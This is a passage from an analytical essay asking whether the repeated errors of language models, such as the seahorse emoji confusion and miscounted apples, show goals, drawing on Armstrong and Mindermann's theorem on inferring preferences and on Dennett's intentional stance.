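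Models also repeat themselves where no one would suspect a goal. Lazaridis and colleagues found that Gemma 4 models fell into loops on long factual lists in up to 95% of attempts, and that rewording the prompt did not stop the loops. If persistence under changed conditions were enough to show a goal, a model that fills a list of constellations with "Volans" would count as wanting to write "Volans".

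The seahorse example can't settle the question, because Soares's test requires the system to bring about the outcome, and no seahorse emoji exists. Researchers could run a better experiment by asking for an emoji that does exist, such as a horse, and blocking its token. A model that was trying to produce the horse might give its Unicode number or explain how to find it on a keyboard. Researchers could also let a model make several wrong attempts and then insert the right emoji into its text. If the model wrote "Wait, no" even after the right emoji, it would be following the pattern of correction.

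The first mistake in the seahorse conversations is a false belief, or at least a false statement. The model answers "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji", but there isn't one. Vogel suggests the model may have picked up the belief from people who share it, or inferred it from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Spicker considers the model's knowledge correct and treats the failure as a problem of output, but that doesn't explain why the model gets this fact wrong.

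Models that know there is no seahorse emoji have no reason to start searching for one. Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*, an undated comparison, reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models correctly said that the emoji does not exist, while Mistral Large insisted that it does. Knowing the fact fixed the error without any change to what the models were trying to do.

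### One behaviour, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour can reveal an agent's goal without further assumptions. This is a problem for all these inferences, which assume that enough behaviour can reveal a goal. The paper describes an agent by a reward function R, which gives how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and faults. The resulting behaviour is the policy π, so p(R) = π.

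An observer sees only the policy, π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward. The table applies this to a model that answers 8 when a list contains ten apples, and every row predicts that answer.

| What the model values | How it turns this into an answer |
|---|---|
| The right total | It tries to count, but a fault turns 10 into 8 |
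| Writing "8" | It does whatever it values most |
| Not writing "8" | It does whatever it values least |
| Nothing | It writes "8" regardless |
| A wrong total | It has the same fault and acts as if it valued the opposite |

More observations don't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the different explanations still fit. If a researcher raises the stakes in the prompt and the model counts more carefully, that can suggest the model valued accuracy all along, but only if we assume it isn't working against its own values.

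Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem either. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that describes x. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so a description of any pair (p, R) that fits can be turned into a description of π with a few extra instructions:

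K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Now take the pair in which the agent values nothing and its planner, pπ, always produces π. A program can build this pair from π with a few more instructions:

K(pπ, 0) ≤ K(π) + c′.

Together these give K(pπ, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′, so no explanation of the agent's behaviour can be much simpler than the one in which the agent has no values. The pair whose reward favours a wrong total is about as simple as the pair whose reward favours the right one, because it only adds two minus signs. The constants c and c′ depend on the programming language and could be large in an odd one, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are small in any reasonable language.

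Methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior usually assume that the agent is roughly rational. Many treat it as noisily rational, using the same formula as MacDermott and colleagues, in which better actions are more probable. This works if the agent's errors are random, but repeated errors of the same kind lead to wrong inferences about its goals.

This can go badly wrong, as with Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 8 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples and so was right only once. Suppose it could choose among 15 answers and valued only the right total. Noisy rationality then gives the right answer a probability of e^β/(e^β + 14) and each wrong answer a probability of 1/(e^β + 14), where β is how strongly value guides the choice. Even the best-fitting value, e^β = 2.8, gives these six answers a probability of only about one in eight million. If the model instead valued writing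 "8", the formula could make them almost certain, so the method would mistake a fault in counting for a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions," which cannot come from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when another person is acting irrationally. It is less clear which assumptions suit a language model, because it did not acquire its habits the way people do.

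### Dennett's reply

Dennett's view of goals, on which MacDermott and colleagues based their measure, is a partial reply. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as when we predict where a falling stone will land. We can rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and goals. Most people who play against a chess program do this, because they can't calculate what its code will do but can expect it to defend its queen. For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways that this stance reliably predicts.

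On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's empty explanation is worse than the ordinary one, because an observer can use the empty explanation only after learning the whole policy. Someone who knows that a chess program aims to win can predict its moves in positions it has never played. The assumption of rationality also rules out the agent that always does what it values least.

But this assumption is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, so Dennett's view doesn't refute their theorem. It explains why the theorem usually causes few problems in practice. The theorem still matters when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour later. Armstrong and Mindermann add that acting on a wrong guess about an agent's values could do the agent great harm by its own standards.

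Dennett also held that when a system malfunctions, we should stop treating it as rational and look at its design. This advice fits the miscounts well. The goal of writing "8" predicts Llama-3.2-1B's answers for apples, but not its correct count of ten copies of the digit 1. We could say that its goal is to write "8" when the items are words and the right total when they are 1s. But each exception makes the goal more like a list of the model's answers, and the list wouldn't predict the next exception. An account of the network's components is more likely to predict it.

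When a model does well at most of a task, the intentional stance can remain useful for predicting its behaviour apart from the errors. A programmer can expect an agent to look for the cause of a bug and try to fix it, even if the agent sometimes miscopies a constant. The programmer can predict where such mistakes will occur from the mechanism that produces them, rather than from the agent's goal.

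### How people treat human slips

People make the same allowance for one another. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 about absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Starting a familiar routine leads them to finish it in the usual way, much as the start of a proverb leads a model to "fonder". We would still assume that they wanted dinner and kept undressing out of habit, not because it was their real goal.

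Consistent slips don't change this judgement. A typist who writes "teh" for "the" every time has an error incoherence of 0, but we don't suppose that they prefer "teh". We also don't conclude from varied slips that someone has no goal. A person who counts a jar of coins three times and gets three different totals may be trying hard to find the right total.

The comparison shows that failing a simple task is not enough to conclude that a model lacks goals. But it gives no reason to think the model has them, because a calculator with a sticking key also gives mostly correct answers with occasional errors. When we attribute goals to people, we rely on much more than their slips. The person in bed gets up when someone calls them to dinner, and the typist corrects "teh" after seeing it on the screen. Both know what they meant to do and change their behaviour to do it.

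Recovery would be informative in a model for the same reason. Suppose an agent miscopies a calibration table, finds the mismatch when it checks its work, and then uses a program to read the original file instead of copying it again. The first error would show only that the agent copies unreliably. The change of method would be better evidence of a goal, especially if researchers blocked the program and the agent found another way to get the numbers right.
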